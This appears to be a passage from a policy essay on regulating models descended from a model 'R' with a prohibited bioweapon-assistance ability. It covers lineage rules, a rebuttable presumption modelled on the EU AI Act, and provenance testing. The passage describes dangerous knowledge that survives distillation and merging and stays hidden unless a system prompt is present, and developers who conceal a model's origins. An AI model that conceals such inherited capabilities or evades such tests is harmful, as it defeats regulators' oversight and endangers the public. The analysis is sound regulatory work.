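A lineage rule puts most of its burden on developers who have done nothing dangerous. In the invented family, the merge is harmless, but its developer would still have to show this. The developers of R's siblings might have to do the same, because provenance tests can confuse siblings with descendants. A large company can tolerate the delay, but a hobbyist might delete the model instead.

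Testing is also hard to do alone, even when the computation is affordable for a small model, as it was in O'Brien and colleagues' experiments. Showing that a model cannot help with a biological weapon requires expert questions about biological weapons, which few governments would want to send to every hobbyist. Approved laboratories would therefore have to run the tests, and if small developers had to pay for them, the rule would favour large companies.

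More seriously, the rule could discourage honesty. Many developers now state which model they started from, because doing so carries no penalty and helps users. If disclosure led to months of testing, some would stop disclosing, and regulators would lose much of the information that a lineage rule needs. Distilled students would be the easiest to hide. The duties on declared descendants would therefore have to be light enough that declaring was better than being caught later.

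### A presumption that developers can rebut

A rebuttable presumption would deal with some of these problems. Regulators would presume that a descendant of R had R's prohibited ability, and the developer could overturn the presumption with evidence. The burden of proof would fall on the developer, who has the training records and saved copies of the model, and harmless descendants could stay lawful.

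The AI Act uses such a presumption for systemic risk. If a modifier passes the one-third threshold on a model with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new model also has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model lacks those capabilities, for example by submitting benchmark results. The modifier bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

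Two details of that procedure would suit a red line on dangerous knowledge. The Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason to lift the classification, because a model with high-impact capabilities still poses systemic risks that its provider must manage. By the same reasoning, showing that R's second student refuses dangerous requests would not clear it. A provider that gets the classification lifted must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or turn out to have been wrong. Similarly, a new method of recovering hidden knowledge could reopen a case.

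The presumption should apply to models built on R's weights, including merges, and to models whose developers collected R's answers to train on. It makes little sense for the web model, whose developer never chose to use R and could not easily have discovered the connection. General behaviour tests would have to cover such models and those trained from scratch. They would also have to catch student models whose developers had hidden their origins, which is the largest weakness of the approach.

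Derivation could then stop counting wherever a developer rebuts the presumption. Once an approved laboratory had cleared the merge, people could build on it without answering for R, unless they used R again or the clearance was withdrawn. This is a better stopping point than a fixed number of generations or a percentage, because it depends on evidence about the prohibited ability. But any mistake in the clearance would carry over to models built on the merge. For example, a laboratory that tested Vo and colleagues' tenth-generation students only without a system prompt would have cleared them.

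The developer's knowledge would still affect the penalty. The developer of the customer-service model would have to withdraw it, because it can still help someone make a weapon. But there would be no good reason to fine that developer, since R had been renamed and its origin was not obvious. The developer who collected R's biology answers would not have that excuse, having known which model they came from.
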